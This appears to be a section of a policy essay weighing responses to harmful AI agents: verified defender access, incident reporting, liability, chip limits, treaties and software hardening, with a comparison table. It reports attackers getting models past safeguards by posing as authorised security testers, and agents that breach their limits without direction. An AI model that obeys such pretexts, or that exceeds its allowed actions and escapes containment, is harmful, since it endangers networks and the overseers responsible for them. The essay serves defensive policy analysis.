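Hugging Face's problem can be remedied without open weights. A provider can check in advance that a customer defends computer systems, then give that customer a version of its model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic already did this for a small group with Mythos 5. Only the provider and the defender have to cooperate, so a foreign developer can't block the arrangement.

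It is difficult to reach enough defenders in time. A hospital or a town council may not know that it needs special access until an attacker is inside its network. Even Hugging Face, which has plenty of AI expertise, discovered the restrictions during an emergency. The stricter classifier that Anthropic had added to Fable 5 about two weeks earlier may have contributed, though nobody has shown this.

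Looser checks would let in more defenders but also more impostors. The hackers who attacked Taiwan got their models to comply by pretending to run an authorised security test, so a provider would need better evidence than the customer's word. Even with verified access, defenders would still have to send their logs to another company, which is one of Hugging Face's concerns.

Hugging Face's lesson, quoted by SC Media, is that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Many organisations could sensibly use an older open-weight model for sensitive logs and a stronger hosted model for finding flaws. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which Hugging Face joined and OpenAI did not, aims to combine open and closed models in a similar way, according to TechSpot.

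This measure helps against both problems, because a defender needs the same tools whether or not a person directed the attack. The evidence that defenders need access is good, but it comes mainly from Hugging Face's experience. There is no comparable evidence yet on how well verification keeps attackers out.

### Shared incident reporting

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had to disclose the July attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take this as evidence that the law needs better rules for sharing information. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, cites a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, that incidents inside companies' own systems can stay hidden because companies feel more pressure to disclose those that harm someone else.

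The scope of a reporting rule matters as much as the duty to report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require reports of incidents after deployment, so it could have excluded the July attack, which began in an internal test. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* asks for standard reports on models that developers use internally and a common format for security alerts about agents.

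In August, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared mechanism for reporting rogue agents, according to *Agents Attack*. On 16 October NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches its limits without anyone directing it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recommends that organisations record near misses in a form other countries can use. Each record would give the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment measures and the effects.

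If a foreign developer refuses to take part, the others can still learn from each other, and victims can report attacks by its models. But reports will miss more attacks as open-weight models spread, because the developer can't see how people use them. The operators may keep no useful records, and those who are criminals won't report anything.

The best evidence for reporting is that OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to disclose three break-ins of its own within about ten days. But Anthropic didn't have to look for them, and a less careful company might not have looked.

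### Liability

Liability can discourage reporting, because a company that reports a break-in may be handing evidence to the people who will sue it. Lawmakers might therefore have to protect honest reports without excusing the harm. CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* lists both liability for crimes by AI agents and "safe harbors" among the topics of a CSIS panel in August. Safe harbors shield a company from some legal claims if it meets set conditions.

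Liability needs less voluntary cooperation than most of the other measures, because a court can order any company within its reach to pay. It suits undirected harm best, since it gives operators a reason to buy better containment. But no one can collect more than the operator has. Suppose an operator's agents have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of doing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so protection that removes the risk for $300,000 a year is worth buying. An operator with only $50 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $50,000 a year, which is less than the protection costs. Compulsory insurance would correct part of this problem.

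The law may not reach a developer abroad, but it can often reach the companies that host the developer's model and the operators who use it. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes duties for these hosts. The duties would not cover a model running on an attacker's own machine. Liability does little to deter misuse, since ransomware gangs already risk prison, and no judgment has yet shown how courts will treat damage caused by agents.

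### Limits on computing hardware

Amodei would rather restrict chips than models. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few companies, so this measure can slow a Chinese developer without its consent. But it requires the governments that control the supply to cooperate and Nvidia to give up sales.

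The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies have still produced the leading open-weight models. The controls haven't prevented capable models from appearing, though they may have made Chinese developers lag further behind than they otherwise would have. Amodei says that distillation lets developers evade part of the restriction, since copying a stronger model takes less computing than training from scratch.

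Hardware limits are less effective once a model's weights are published, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and an attacker can rent them. The limits might make a swarm of 20,000 agents harder to launch, but they would hardly affect a small group of agents. They also wouldn't prevent accidents at American developers, which will keep buying chips.

### International agreement

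Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

His reasoning is less encouraging when applied to hacking. Governments use cyberattacks to spy on each other, and a Chinese state group had already used Claude for this in 2025. A government may want to keep an ability that it would like to deny to criminals. Undirected attacks are a more promising subject, since no government gains from agents it can't control. The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September could at least help each side establish whether an attack was deliberate.

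An agreement also needs some way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. An AI agreement could face the same problem, because a government might test the models it publishes and keep a more dangerous one secret. The agreement could still delay the spread of open weights, but it would do little to prevent attacks by states.

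### Hardening software: the lesson of WannaCry

Hardening means making systems more difficult to break into by repairing flaws, replacing weak passwords and limiting what an intruder can reach. It works against both escaped agents and agents used by criminals, whoever made the model. The repairs still protect systems if a developer abroad publishes a dangerous model without warning.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a useful test of how quickly people make such repairs. WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself between Windows computers. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it exploited on 14 March, 59 days before the attack began on 12 May. The attack still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. The service's digital agency had told trusts in March and again in April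 to install the patch.

The patch protected the computers that had it, but many organisations had not installed it because they had old machines, feared disrupting essential equipment or did not treat the warning as urgent. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, another attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw and did billions of dollars of damage. NotPetya also spread in other ways, so unpatched computers only partly explain its success.

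An open-weight lag of four to seven months is longer than the 59 days between the release of the patch and the WannaCry attack, but defenders can't use all of it to install patches. They first have to find the flaws with a frontier model, and software makers have to fix them. If this takes two months, and half of the remaining systems install the patch each month after that, a quarter of the systems are still exposed when attackers catch up after a four-month lag. With a seven-month lag, about 3 per cent are. The real figures would probably be worse, because some machines never get patches.

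AI may also shorten the time between a patch and an attack, since GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from published patches. If AI finds many flaws and software makers publish patches faster than customers can install them, attackers could benefit. Automatic updates would help more than another warning, and so would money for hospitals and other organisations with old equipment.

Exposed credentials and predictable passwords helped the attackers at Hugging Face and in Taiwan. Patches don't fix these weaknesses, but organisations can correct them now, without waiting for a frontier model to find them.

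### The measures compared

The table rates how well each measure works against undirected harm and misuse. These ratings are judgements. A "capable holdout" is a developer abroad that can match the frontier within months and refuses to take part. Hardening and verified access depend least on such a developer's cooperation, so they are the most useful measures to start before open-weight models catch up with the frontier. Testing and staged release can prevent more harm at the source, but only if nearly every capable open-weight developer accepts them.

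| Measure | Undirected harm | Misuse | Who must cooperate | Effect of one capable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Helps if the tests are well contained | Helps if a failed test can stop publication | Developers and evaluators | Its model spreads untested |
| Delayed or staged release | Helps a little | Buys time | All leading open-weight developers | The delay ends when it publishes |
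| Verified access for defenders | Helps victims respond | Helps defenders find flaws first | Providers of hosted models and defenders | Little |
| Shared incident reporting | Strong for developers, weaker for small operators | Helps if victims share what they find | Developers, operators and victims | Others learn less about its models |
| Liability | Strong for operators that can pay | Weak | Legislators, courts and insurers | Courts may reach only its hosts and users |
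| Limits on computing hardware | Very little | Slows training and large attacks | Chipmakers and the governments that control supply | Slows it without its consent, unless it gets chips another way |
| International agreement | Promising if countries share incidents | Difficult, because states also hack | Governments with capable developers | Could undo much of the benefit |
| Hardening of software | Strong where people install it | Strong where people install it | Software makers and everyone who runs their products | None on repairs already installed |
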